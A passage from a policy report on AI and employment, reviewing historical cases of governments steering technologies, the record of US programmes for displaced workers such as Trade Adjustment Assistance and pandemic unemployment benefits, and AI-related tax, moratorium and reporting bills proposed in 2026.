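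Other studies found larger and longer-lasting harm. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and found that the law led about a third of apps to leave, and that half as many new apps appeared in the following quarters. The number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40%, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, so the losses were not limited to apps that nobody wanted.

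Websites also lost visitors. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation on Online Usage Behavior* (2024) estimates, from data on 6,387 websites, that weekly visits were 4.9% lower three months after the law took effect and 10% lower after 18 months. The smallest sites suffered most, though nearly a quarter of sites gained visits. *The Impact of Privacy Laws on Online User Behavior* (2021) finds that audiences remained more concentrated on popular sites a year and a half after the law took effect.

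The benefits for privacy are less clear. The review *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) reports that websites used fewer trackers and shared fewer identifiers, but that the structure of the tracking industry changed little. The NBER summary describes European apps as less intrusive, whereas *Before and after GDPR* (2021) found no large effect on third-party tracking in British Android apps. The two results may differ because an app can ask its users for less information and still contain the same trackers.

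Ignorance of the technology does not explain these problems, since Johnson and colleagues cite warnings from as early as 2011 that large companies would find privacy rules easier to follow. Weak enforcement better explains the small benefits. In a survey by the central EU privacy regulator, 21 of 30 national authorities said they had too few staff, too little money or inadequate technology. Regulators issued no major fines in the web technology industry until December 2020, two and a half years after the deadline. In the meantime, most sites that asked for consent made it easier to accept tracking than to refuse it.

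Officials who cannot tell whether a website follows a privacy rule would have even more trouble with a rule requiring AI to complement workers. This is a practical argument for building some government capacity before steering AI. It applies less to equal taxes on labour and machines, which existing tax offices could collect.

### Paying for vaccines and solar panels

Cochrane struggled to think of a case where a government had helped innovation by steering a new technology. When his interviewer suggested the advance purchase of mRNA vaccines, he agreed that it was "a great one". In July 2020, the US government promised Pfizer and BioNTech $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of a Covid-19 vaccine if regulators authorised it, which they did that December. Officials also ordered other types of vaccine, because nobody knew which would work.

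Governments' advance purchases of COVID-19 vaccines influenced how many doses companies made and how soon. Drug companies would have looked for a vaccine anyway because demand was so widespread, but guaranteed orders made it less risky to prepare for mass production before the trials had finished. Earlier public research had also made mRNA vaccines possible, so the purchases were only partly responsible for the result.

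Governments could define the result they wanted and check it with a trial lasting a few months, without having to choose the winning design. A health service could make a similar promise to buy AI that helps nurses treat more patients safely. Promising to pay for AI that raises demand for nurses would be much harder, because the effect on their jobs and pay might take years to appear and would depend on what other hospitals did.

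Governments came closer to choosing a winner when they supported solar power. From 2000, Germany guaranteed producers of solar electricity a high price for 20 years, and other countries subsidized it too. As demand grew, manufacturers learned to make panels more cheaply. The price has fallen by about 20% each time the total number of panels ever produced doubled. Ten doublings at that rate reduce the price by 89%.

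The subsidies probably deserve much of the credit, because solar power was too expensive to attract many customers without them. Cheaper silicon and huge Chinese factories also helped, although the factories were built partly to meet European demand. Engineers had been making solar cells for almost half a century when the subsidies began, and pollution from coal was the kind of clear market failure that Gans cannot find in AI.

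Solar subsidies also show that a government can steer a technology without controlling who gets the jobs. Germany's subsidies helped make solar power cheap, and German customers paid much of the early cost. But Chinese companies took over most of the world's panel production, and many German manufacturers went bankrupt.

### British weavers and the long wait for higher wages

British textiles are the best-known case of a government letting machines spread freely. Spinning machines came first and helped handloom weavers by making yarn cheaper. Power looms later took over the weaving, and handloom weavers' pay and conditions deteriorated, according to Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026). David Ricardo, a leading economist of the time, had believed that machines would necessarily help workers, but he changed his mind after seeing what happened to the weavers.

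Weavers did well in the early stages of mechanisation, but this did not last. Hiring figures for firms that adopt AI today could be misleading in the same way, because AI that helps staff do more may come before AI that does the whole job.

Wages lagged across the economy as well. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% and real wages by 12%, according to figures from the economic historian Robert Allen in Conversable Economist's *Is the US Economy Having an Engels' Pause?* (2019). Wages therefore fell by about 23% relative to output per worker. The lag was worst from 1800 to 1840, when output per worker rose by 37%, wages stagnated and the rate of profit doubled, as Allen (2005) found in *Capital Accumulation, Technological Change, and the Distribution of Income*. After the middle of the nineteenth century, wages grew about as fast as productivity.

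These figures are less exact than they look, because historians piece together wages and prices from scattered records. Wars, poor harvests and a growing population also affected living standards, so machines were not the only cause of the gap.

Economists draw opposite lessons from the delay. In *Engels' Pause*, Allen argues that new technology raised the demand for capital, which made profits soar, and that those profits funded the investment that sustained growth. If he is right, heavy taxes on profits might have lengthened the delay. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, put more weight on the kind of technology and workers' bargaining power. They argue that automation raises wages only if it comes with new tasks that make labour more productive or with enough hiring in related industries, and that wages are unlikely to rise when workers cannot push for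 a share of the gains. On their account, better choices could have shortened the delay.

Cochrane accepts that skilled weavers lost wages, but points out that textile jobs increased dramatically and everybody got cheaper clothes. He also thinks even a dangerous factory was much better than farm work. These claims are compatible with Allen's figures, because total employment can grow while pay stagnates. Acemoglu and Johnson add that cotton weavers' real wages did not rise for decades, even though cotton became one of Britain's largest industries.

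The British government was not neutral either. Parliament banned trade unions from 1799 to 1824 and made breaking textile machinery punishable by death in 1812. The weavers' experience is therefore poor evidence of what happens when a government lets companies choose their technology but protects workers' right to organise or pays generous benefits.

How long a similar delay in wage growth would last with AI depends on what ended the first one. If wages recovered once the economy had grown by a certain amount, faster growth would make them recover sooner. Output per worker took 40 years to rise by 37%, but at 5% a year it would take six and a half years. If recovery depended on children learning new trades or on political reform, AI might produce the same growth in a few years without making wages recover much sooner.

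### Aviation and social media

Cochrane's case for dealing with problems as they appear is stronger for aircraft. He says no regulator told Orville Wright how to set the flaps, and the industry became safe as people found and fixed problems. The Wright brothers first flew in 1903, and the United States did not begin licensing pilots and certifying aircraft nationally until 1926. The approach worked partly because a crash has a date, a location and wreckage that investigators can examine, while a slow fall in hiring leaves much less to investigate. It also needed those investigators, who are a form of response capacity.

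Social media is closer to AI in this respect. In 1996, before the large platforms existed, Congress gave online services broad protection from lawsuits over what their users posted, then left them mostly alone. Researchers still disagree about how much the platforms have harmed teenagers, because heavy users differ from light users in many other ways. Cochrane lists the fear that Twitter would rot people's brains among passing panics, while McAfee's reader in The Geek Way cites social media as proof that Congress will not respond.

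The record does not fully support either view. The evidence of harm is too uncertain to show what an early rule would have achieved, and some of the proposed rules would have soon become outdated. Cochrane's interviewer recalls that five or six years earlier, economists and lawyers were debating whether to regulate platforms like public utilities, and then AI disrupted the whole sector. Governments can also respond late. In December 2025, Australia began requiring platforms to keep children under 16 from holding accounts, but by then, more than 20 years after Facebook's launch, a generation had grown up with social media.

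### What these cases can show about AI

The cases differ in what governments were trying to change and how much they knew.

| Case | What governments tried to change | What they knew at the time | How far policy explains the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power in the US | Supply at first, then safety | Radiation was dangerous, but the chance of a serious accident was uncertain | Partly |
| GM crops in the EU | Safety and use | Little about long-term effects | Largely, along with public opinion |
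| GDPR | Use of personal data | A good deal about the technology and the risk to competition | Largely in the first weeks, less clearly later |
| mRNA vaccines | Speed and quantity | Exactly what result they wanted, but not which design would work | Partly |
| Solar power | Cost and use | The technology worked and coal caused pollution | Probably a good deal |
| British textiles | Very little about the machines | Almost nothing about long-run wages | Unclear, because war and population growth also mattered |
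| Social media in the US | Very little | Little at first | Unclear, because the harm is in dispute |

None of these governments mainly aimed to make a technology raise demand for workers, which is what Acemoglu wants from AI. Jobs were at most a side benefit, as with solar power. The cases can show whether officials tend to enforce rules, correct mistakes or spend money well, but are poor evidence on whether officials could recognise AI that complements workers.

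People on each side also chose cases that suit them. The examples against steering are mostly restrictions, and the examples in favour are subsidies and purchases. A different selection would reverse the pattern. Britain and France spent heavily on Concorde, a supersonic airliner that never recovered its development costs, while restrictions on leaded petrol and ozone-damaging chemicals worked well. The cases are too few, and their countries and centuries too varied, to calculate a useful success rate for steering.

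The closest precedent is "The Triple Revolution", which proposed that governments license automation to limit hardship. The proposal was never tried, and unemployment was already falling when it was made. If President Johnson had agreed to it, officials would have been controlling the speed of computerisation to solve a problem that tax cuts and faster growth were about to reduce. That is a good reason to find out why people are losing work before restricting the machines, although the coal miners of Appalachia needed help whatever the cause of their job losses.

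## How well government programmes have dealt with job loss

If governments don't steer AI and instead help people afterwards, much depends on how well that help works. The United States has run programmes for workers who lost their jobs to imports and for tens of millions who lost theirs in the pandemic. Some of these programmes helped their participants a lot, but help often reached too few people or came too late.

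### The China shock

Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2025) estimate in *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* that competition from Chinese factories eliminated 1.5 to 2 million American manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007. That was about a quarter of the fall in manufacturing jobs in those years. The losses were a small share of all American jobs, but they were concentrated in towns that made goods such as furniture, textiles and home electronics.

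The same three economists had measured its early effects in *The China Syndrome*, which compares 722 local labour markets from 1990 to 2007. For every extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade, yearly wage income fell by $549 per working-age adult, while government payments rose by only $58 per resident. Residents include children and pensioners, so the two figures are not directly comparable. If about two thirds of residents are of working age, the extra payments come to roughly $90 per working-age adult, or about a sixth of the lost wages.

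| Type of payment | Extra dollars a year per resident |
|---|---|
| Medical benefits, mainly Medicare and Medicaid | 18.27 |
| Social Security retirement benefits | 10.00 |
| Disability insurance | 8.40 |
| Income assistance, including food aid | 7.20 |
| Help with education and training | 3.71 |
| Unemployment insurance | 3.42 |
| Trade Adjustment Assistance | 0.23 |
| All payments, including types not listed | 57.73 |

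Several of these estimates are imprecise, but Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), the one programme designed for people who lose their jobs to imports, clearly supplied almost none of the money. Much more came from retirement and disability benefits, which mostly go to people who have stopped working, so the aid did more to help people leave work than to help them find it.

Chinese competition stopped intensifying around 2010, but Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021), in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, found that employment rates and incomes in the exposed areas remained lower through 2019, the last year they studied. Other employers took on few of the people who would have worked in factories, and few residents moved away.

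Some places coped much better than others. The areas around Hickory and Raleigh, both in North Carolina, were among the most exposed in the country. In 2000, 43% of working-age people around Hickory worked in manufacturing and 16% had a degree, compared with 17% and 34% around Raleigh. Across the United States, areas with many graduates, like Raleigh, lost factory jobs but eventually made up for them in other industries, while in areas with few graduates, like Hickory, other employers cut jobs too.

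In the 2025 study, Autor and colleagues followed people as well as places, and found that the recovery in jobs largely bypassed the original factory workers. By 2013 the exposed areas had replaced all the jobs they had lost, mostly with low-paid work in shops, restaurants, schools and clinics. But newcomers, especially young people, women and immigrants, took most of these jobs. Most of the original workers stayed in manufacturing until they retired, and their pay fell behind that of similar workers elsewhere. Only the best-paid third had caught up by 2019.

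More than half of the long-run fall in factory employment came from young people who never entered manufacturing. Today's weak hiring of beginners in AI-exposed jobs looks similar. Programmes for laid-off workers don't help either group, because these people were never hired into the jobs.

Critics think the China shock was smaller than first estimated. According to AEI's *You Autor Know*, later studies that corrected problems with the method tend to reduce the shock's estimated effect by more than half. These lower estimates make the government's response look a little better, though not good.

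### Why Trade Adjustment Assistance missed most people

Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) in 1962 as part of a bargain in which unions would accept lower tariffs if the government helped the workers harmed by them. In its modern form, TAA paid for retraining and extra months of unemployment benefits. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026) describes how unevenly officials ran the programme. They approved none of the 26 applications they received in the first six years. After Congress loosened the rules in 1974, approvals rose, covering nearly 700,000 workers in 1980. The Reagan administration was stricter, and the approval rate fell from 81% in 1980 to under 15% in the following two years.

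Between 2004 and 2006, at the height of the China shock, TAA covered an average of about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year began training. At that pace, it would have covered about 900,000 workers over seven years and trained at most 350,000. If imports destroyed two million jobs, it would have covered less than half of the workers affected and trained at most about one in six. If AEI's critics are right that the figure is nearer one million, it would have trained at most about a third.

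The numbers are low partly because workers had to show that they had lost their jobs because of trade. Autor and colleagues object to this requirement in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, because losing a job presumably does as much harm whether the cause is an import or a machine. Such a test would be even harder to apply to AI. Economists with payroll records for millions of people still disagree about what AI has done to junior hiring, so a laid-off claims adjuster could hardly prove to an official that AI was the reason they lost their job.

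Help for whole towns was smaller still, and slow. After the North American Free Trade Agreement of the 1990s, the government set up a fund for counties that had lost jobs because of it. The fund took over three years to write its guidelines and start paying out, and received less than $45 million in all.

Congress let Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) lapse in 2022. By March 2026 it served only workers whom officials had already approved, and the Trump administration had proposed closing it. Unions had called it "burial insurance" since the 1970s, meaning that it gave workers a small payment instead of protecting their jobs.

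Leibenluft's more serious charge is that politicians used the programme as an excuse to avoid trade policies that might have prevented some of the losses. The government could have used special safeguards against surges of Chinese imports, for example, but did not. Governments that build response capacity first and consider steering AI later run a similar risk, because the promise of help can weaken the case for prevention even if the help never comes.

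### What the programme did for people who got in

For decades most experts thought TAA also failed the people it reached. A 2012 evaluation for the Labor Department put its net cost to society at $53,802 per participant. Participants spent so long in training that they earned less in total over four years than similar unemployed people, although by the end their earnings had almost caught up. But those four years included the Great Recession, and people who sign up for retraining may differ from those who don't in ways that surveys don't record.

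Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, found a way round the second problem. The Labor Department assigned each application to an investigator, and some investigators approved far more than others. Two groups of workers from the same industry could therefore get different decisions because different investigators handled their applications. Hyman compared such groups to estimate the effect of TAA itself, using 20 years of census records on about 300,000 workers.

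Workers who got TAA gave up about $10,000 in income while they trained. Ten years later they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who did not get it. About a third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from working more. In the areas with the highest unemployment, TAA also made people about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another local labour market and 28 points more likely to change industry.

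These are good results for a programme with such a poor reputation, but they are modest next to the loss. In a paper for the Hamilton Project, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (2011) put the typical loss by retirement at about $220,000 for a worker who had been with an employer for many years, so TAA offset less than a quarter of it.

The yearly gain also shrank to nothing by the tenth year. It faded only in states where training was short, so Hyman thinks the new skills went out of date. He estimates that the programme returned between 0% and 9.1% a year on its cost, including the income trainees gave up, and considers this cautious. If AI makes skills go out of date faster than they did in the 2000s, the return could be lower, since trainees would have less time to earn back the income they gave up.

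TAA also included wage insurance. If a worker aged 50 or over took a new job at lower pay, the government covered up to half of the difference for up to two years, up to a total of $10,000. Somebody who went from $50,000 a year to $40,000 could get up to $5,000 a year. Unlike the rest of TAA, wage insurance did not require training.

Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers who lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50, who should otherwise be much alike. Their sample covers 76,500 workers at about 1,000 firms. They report in *Wage Insurance* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024) that eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years, but this advantage had disappeared after four. Over those four years, eligible workers earned about $18,000 more, not counting the subsidy. The extra tax they paid and the reduction in their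 unemployment benefits fully covered the cost to the government.

Most of the gain came from going back to work sooner, and the new jobs were no worse than those that other workers found. Few programmes for displaced workers have done as well for so little money. The three economists warn that a national scheme might work less well, because employers who knew that many applicants had a subsidy could offer lower wages. Their results also come from people around 50 with long careers. Wage insurance would not help a 23-year-old who has never had an office job, because there is no previous wage to insure.

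### Which training works, and at what scale

Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues liked retraining best of the policies they were asked about, but expected it to raise labour force participation by only one percentage point. The evidence on training is mixed, with large differences between programmes.

The best results come from sectoral programmes, which train people for particular jobs that local employers are trying to fill. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviews four randomised evaluations with 6,465 participants. Each programme screened its applicants and then assigned places by lottery. In the year after training, applicants who won a place earned 14% to 39% more than those who did not. In the three evaluations with a longer follow-up, the gains were still between 12% and 34% after five to eleven years, whereas gains from job training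 usually fade.

Participants had better jobs than the control group, but were not much more likely to be employed. WorkAdvance, which trained people in New York, Ohio and Oklahoma, more than doubled the share who worked in the industries it targeted, such as information technology and health care. The programmes taught skills that led to a recognised certificate, which people could take to any employer. Firms tend to provide too little of this kind of training because a competitor may hire the worker after they have paid for it.

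Careful selection explains part of the success. Applicants had to pass reading and maths tests, and sometimes a drug test, and attend several interviews before they could enter the lottery. The comparison is fair because the people who lost the lottery had passed the same screening, but the results apply to motivated people with reasonable basic skills. When two WorkAdvance sites moved from placing people in jobs quickly to training them first, their results suggested that the training mattered too. A third site, which taught environmental clean-up, had little effect on earnings.

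Most people in these trials were low-paid or out of work and had no degree. Raising a $20,000 salary by a fifth is different from restoring the income of an accountant who earned $90,000. Some of the most successful programmes prepared people for entry-level work in computer support and financial operations. AI may soon do much of that work, so even a well-designed programme would have to keep changing what it taught.

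Results are weaker when the government trains people on a large scale. Its two main programmes for adults and displaced workers served about seven million job seekers at a cost of $1.8 billion, or about $260 each. To evaluate them, the research firm Mathematica randomly assigned more than 34,000 people in 28 randomly chosen areas to one of three levels of help between 2011 and 2013. The lowest level was basic information about jobs, the middle level added time with a member of staff, and the highest also offered money for training.

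Personal help from staff raised earnings by $3,300 to $7,100, or 7% to 20%, over the follow-up period, according to D'Amico, Dunham and colleagues (2015), in *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers*. Offering training as well did not raise earnings further within 30 months. Many people who did not get the offer found training elsewhere, so the experiment tested the extra federal money more than training itself. Fortson, Rotz and colleagues (2017) caution that the results might have differed in a stronger economy or with better funding.

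A newer study, *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* by Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, is more encouraging about workers in AI-exposed jobs. It examined 1.9 million periods of federally funded training between 2012 and 2024, comparing trainees with similar people who received only job-search help. Trainees from highly exposed occupations earned about $1,000 more per quarter before 2020, and $3,000 more by 2022–2024. Most of the increase came from moving to jobs that AI affects less.

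The newer study did not assign anyone at random, so some of the gain may reflect who chose to train. The two results are also compatible, because the experiment ended long before the period in which returns rose. But if the gain depends on moving to less exposed work, it will last only while that work is available and not crowded with other trainees. A trial of a few hundred people can't show what would happen if a million former office workers trained as nurses and electricians.

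### How fast the government paid in 2020

Training takes months or years, so most people who lost their jobs in a sudden shock would depend on cash payments. During the pandemic, Congress expanded unemployment benefits within weeks, and the Census Bureau estimated that these benefits kept 5.5 million people out of poverty in 2020.

Unemployment payments were often late. States are supposed to make at least 87% of first payments within two or three weeks, but in the spring of 2020 most fell far short. States took more than a month on average to begin paying the self-employed and others who did not normally qualify, because they had to build a new programme while their offices were overwhelmed with ordinary claims.

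Some members of Congress wanted to replace a set share of each person's lost wages. Many states' old computer systems could not do the calculation, so Congress instead added a flat $600 a week to everyone's unemployment benefits. As a result, most recipients got more in benefits than they had earned at work, which helped to turn some politicians against extending the payments.

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, estimated in 2023 that fraudsters had taken between $100 billion and $135 billion, or 11% to 15% of all unemployment benefits paid during the pandemic. The Labor Department's inspector general estimated improper payments, which also include honest mistakes, at $191 billion or more. The programme for the self-employed was especially vulnerable to fraud because states had no wage records for these workers, and until the end of 2020 applicants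 could simply declare that they were eligible.

Accepting some of the fraud was justified to get money out quickly, since weeks of checks would have left millions of honest people without money. But the choice between speed and preventing fraud was so stark only because states could not check identities quickly. With a working system, they could have paid people faster and lost less money to fraud.

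Germany already had a short-time work scheme, *Kurzarbeit*, when the pandemic began. Under the scheme, a firm that is short of orders cuts its employees' hours instead of dismissing them, and the state replaces 60% of the net pay they lose, or 67% if they have children. The scheme is about a century old, and firms had used it heavily in the 2009 recession, so in March 2020 the government only had to relax the conditions. By April about six million people were on it.

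Employers paid the money through their normal payrolls and claimed it back afterwards, so the state dealt with firms it already knew instead of millions of individuals. German unemployment rose by little more than one percentage point that year, while the American rate rose from 3.5% to almost 15%. The comparison somewhat overstates Germany's advantage, because American statistics count people on temporary layoff as unemployed and German statistics count short-time workers as employed. Even so, German workers stayed with their employers and continued to be paid without having to apply for anything.

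*Kurzarbeit* is a good example of a prepared response but a poor model for AI, because it preserves jobs until demand recovers. If software has permanently taken over the work of an accounts department, paying the firm to keep the staff on short hours only postpones their search for other work. Since April 2024, Germany has also replaced part of the pay that employees lose while retraining for a different job at the same firm because their old one is changing or disappearing.

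The United States has only partly repaired its unemployment system. Congress provided $2 billion for repairs in 2021 but later took back half. Many states now check applicants' identities better, and the Labor Department offers states a service that lets applicants verify their identity online or at a post office. But the Government Accountability Office put the unemployment system on its list of high-risk programmes in 2022, and the special programme for the self-employed expired in 2021. If the same surge of claims came now, the government would probably stop more of the fraud, but it would have to create much of the coverage again.

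### What carries over to AI

The China shock destroyed at most two million jobs over seven years, or fewer than 300,000 a year. If AI displaced eight or nine million people over a decade, as Acemoglu's July estimate could imply, that would be about 850,000 a year. Trade Adjustment Assistance paid for up to two years of training at about $10,000 a year, plus $15,000 a year in benefits. Giving the full two years of support to 850,000 more people each year would cost around $43 billion a year. That is more than 20 times what the two main federal training programmes cost, but only a twentieth of the $850 billion that the government spent on pandemic unemployment benefits. The country could afford it, but finding enough teachers and places on good courses would be harder, and small programmes with strict admissions give little idea of how long that would take.

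AI would probably displace workers in different places than the China shock did. Office work is spread across most cities, so fewer towns would lose their main employer, and many displaced workers would have other jobs within reach. They would also often have more education than the workers displaced by the China shock. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* estimates that 23.9 million of the 34.7 million Americans in the most exposed quarter of jobs are better able than average to cope with a job change.

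That estimate describes how well workers could cope if they lost their jobs, but it doesn't measure how many openings they would find if millions lost their jobs at once. Raleigh recovered from the China shock because industries that employ graduates were growing, and those industries are now among the most exposed to AI. In Hyman's study, TAA helped people in the hardest-hit areas move to better places and other industries, which is possible only if the shock leaves some places and industries unaffected.

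All the successful programmes depend on other jobs being available. Wage insurance gets people into work faster if employers are hiring, and sectoral training starts from a list of vacancies. In a slow transition like the one Jones and Tonetti describe, other work would probably remain, and the evidence suggests that well-funded help could make up a useful part of people's losses. If automation went as fast as in Korinek and Suh's aggressive scenario, wages would collapse in about three years, so someone who started a two-year course at the outset would have about a year to benefit from it.

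Cash payments can help people even when there are no jobs to fill, and during the pandemic the US government sent them to tens of millions of people within months. But those payments were temporary, and Congress approved them when nearly everyone expected the jobs to return. Supporting people whose jobs were permanently gone would mean paying them for many years, which none of these programmes has tried on a large scale.

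## Current policy proposals under each approach

Members of Congress have proposed versions of most of the measures that either side wants, including a tax on AI and longer unemployment benefits. As of early December 2026, none of the federal bills described here had become law. Unfinished bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats wrote most of these bills. They won both houses in the November elections, as WilmerHale reports in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, but President Trump could still veto what they pass.

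### Brakes, steers, buffers and shifts

Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), which came out two weeks before the statement, sorts the proposals into four classes. One class, brakes, is a form of steering that slows the replacement of workers without discouraging AI use in general. In 2025, for example, Illinois banned the use of AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals.

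Steering policies influence the choices of employers and workers. New York legislators have introduced bills that would tax companies for replacing workers or withhold subsidies from those companies, and Acemoglu would recognise this as steering. Brookings also counts efforts to draw young people into nursing and the building trades as steering. McAfee could support those efforts because they don't try to direct the technology.

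Buffers, such as unemployment insurance, retraining and wage insurance, reduce the harm to people who lose work. Most of the policies that response capacity would deliver are buffers. Shifts, such as a shorter working week or a public fund that owns shares in AI companies, change the role of paid work. They fit neither approach well. A public fund, for example, would not influence what companies build, and it would pay people whether or not there had been a shock.

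Brookings wants governments to use all four classes and gives priority to buying time. That suggests using brakes first, so that governments have time to repair the buffers. But the brakes that states have enacted so far would buy very little time because, by Brookings' account, they cover only a fraction of the AI uses that threaten jobs, and many exist mainly to protect patients and consumers.

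### Moratoria and taxes

| Proposal | Sponsors | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre moratorium | Sen. Sanders, Rep. Ocasio-Cortez | Stop new AI data centres until safeguards exist | Introduced March 2026 |
| American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act | Sen. Sanders | Tax AI and distribute the money to Americans | Introduced June 2026 |
| Data-centre tax reform and National Workforce Transition Fund | Sen. Warner | Limit immediate deductions for data centres and spend the revenue on retraining | Announced July 2026 |
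| AI Tax and Work Protection Act | Reps. Casar, Foushee and Jacobs | Tax AI sales to pay for public jobs | Introduced August 2026, in committee |
| Data-centre tax package | Sen. Wyden | Add a new tax on data centres and remove some of their tax breaks | Draft, October 2026 |

The proposed moratorium on AI data centers would last until the government had protected Americans from AI's dangers, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Data Center Moratorium Introduced by Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez* (2026). Fortune (2026) judged it unlikely to advance, but it has gained support since then. Guggenheim reports that Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee responsible for energy, called in June for a freeze on construction. Pallone would normally become the committee's chairman in January. Moderate Democrats such as Josh Gottheimer oppose a freeze because they fear falling behind China.

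A moratorium only loosely fits Brookings' definition of a brake, because it would limit AI itself. It could still make job losses more gradual, as scarce computing power does in Restrepo's model. But it would hold back all kinds of AI, and American firms could rent computing power abroad.

Rep. Greg Casar's bill would tax tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies use to measure and charge for use. Companies would pay on the value of the tokens they sell or on their revenue from AI products, whichever is higher (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). The money would go to a new Work Protection Administration, which would give grants to states, cities, unions and others to create jobs in areas such as house building and child care.

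Casar says the tax would also save jobs by offsetting the tax advantage of automation, but it would save few at its starting rates. According to PolicyRisk, which summarises bills, these are 2% for tokens and 3% for transactions while unemployment is at or below 5%. In the earlier example of an insurance clerk who costs $50,000 a year, a 3% tax would raise the price of the $48,000 software to $49,440, so the employer would still buy it. The tax would have to exceed 4.2% to change that decision.

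The bill's tax rate would rise with unemployment, so it might eventually become high enough to have a steering effect, but it would also rise in a recession unrelated to AI. The bill is better understood as a way to pay for response capacity, with some steering as a side effect. Its provision on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, comes closest to steering. A company running one would pay the tax only if it used the model to cut its workforce costs, and tax officials would have to work out whether it had.

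The proposals from Warner and Wyden are even less like the equal taxes that Acemoglu wants. Wyden would take research credits and immediate deductions away from data centres, but an insurer that bought software instead of hiring a clerk could still deduct the software's full cost immediately. The taxes on the clerk's wages would stay the same. Wyden's Senate Finance Committee staff (2026) say in a white paper that the plan "will not end data center development" and is meant to raise money for affected communities and workers.

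### Measuring the effects

The bills to collect information have more support from both parties.

| Proposal | Sponsors | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Sens. Warner (D) and Hawley (R); Reps. Horsford (D), Jacobs (D) and Moylan (R) | Make large companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs | Announced in the Senate in November 2025, introduced in the House in June 2026 |
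| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Sens. Banks (R) and Hickenlooper (D) | Add questions about AI to federal surveys and set up a research hub | Introduced December 2025, Senate hearing July 2026 |
| Economy of the Future Commission Act | Sens. Warner (D) and Rounds (R); Reps. Obernolte (R) and Jacobs (D) | Create a commission to recommend laws | Introduced March and April 2026 |

Since 2025, New York has asked large employers, in the notices they must file before mass layoffs, whether AI was a cause. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that no employer said yes in the first year. Yet the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas counted 142,393 US job cuts that employers attributed to AI between January and November 2026, or 21% of all the cuts it recorded. New York has about 6% of the country's population, so its proportional share would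 be more than 8,000.

Some of those cuts were probably too small to require a notice. Companies also have more reason to mention AI to investors, who may take it as a sign of efficiency, than on a government form. Brookings notes that critics accuse some firms of "AI washing", or blaming AI for layoffs caused by overhiring. So neither the notices nor the announcements are a reliable count of job cuts caused by AI.

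Connecticut began a similar requirement in October, and California passed one in September. Giella says California's rule takes effect in July 2027, while KQED's *California Will Soon Require Employers to State It Plainly* (2026) gives the date as 1 January. California will also publish quarterly summaries of the reports.

Even honest reports of layoffs would miss the weak hiring of young people. At the Senate hearing in July, Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a think tank, said the data on young workers were more consistent with slower hiring than with layoffs. Jacobs says the federal reports would cover changes in hiring too, but an employer may not know whether it would have filled a job without AI.

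Palagashvili's proposal, described in Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026), is more useful. The government would link firms' survey answers about AI to their actual hiring and wages, and employers would add each worker's occupation to the wage records they already file. This is close to what Humlum and Vestergaard did in Denmark, and it doesn't depend on employers saying why they dismissed workers. The Banks and Hickenlooper bill would supply the survey questions, though companies would share their AI adoption data voluntarily.

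Collecting better statistics is also cheap. Casar's bill includes $20 million a year for the Bureau of Labor Statistics to study AI's effects on work, including lower pay and shorter hours. In January 2026, the British government announced an AI and Future of Work Unit to monitor AI's effects on jobs.

A commission would take longer to produce anything. MeriTalk reports that the one Warner and Rounds propose would deliver two reports over 13 months, on training, unemployment insurance and tax. If Congress created it in the spring of 2027, the final report would arrive in the middle of 2028 at the earliest. According to the November forecasts of Lifland and colleagues, AI would probably have overtaken the best human AI researchers by then. The commission would also repeat work on unemployment insurance that earlier commissions did in 1980 and 1996. It would be more useful on tax, where economists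 still disagree about what to do.

### Supporting people who lose work

The most complete proposal for reforming unemployment benefits is Wyden's Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, which he introduced on 23 October with fellow Democrats Chuck Schumer, Michael Bennet and Elizabeth Warren. It would set national minimum standards for benefits and cover more kinds of workers. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, considered it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled committee.

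Unemployment benefits would last 52 weeks once the unemployment rate reached 8.5%, compared with the present standard of up to 26 weeks. The rate is now a little over 4%, so about seven million more people would have to be out of work before anyone got the full 52 weeks.

Two other parts of the bill do not depend on the unemployment rate in this way. A "jobseeker's allowance" would help people whom ordinary unemployment insurance does not cover, such as gig workers. If it also covered people looking for their first job, it would reach the group that AI seems to have affected most. "Transition Wages" would pay displaced workers for up to 26 more weeks while they learned new skills. Blake also mentions income support of up to two years during retraining.

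Transition Wages are for people who lost their jobs because of technological change. Applicants may have to prove that technology was the cause, which would repeat a weakness of Trade Adjustment Assistance. The jobseeker's allowance avoids this problem because eligibility depends only on a person's situation, not on why they lost their job.

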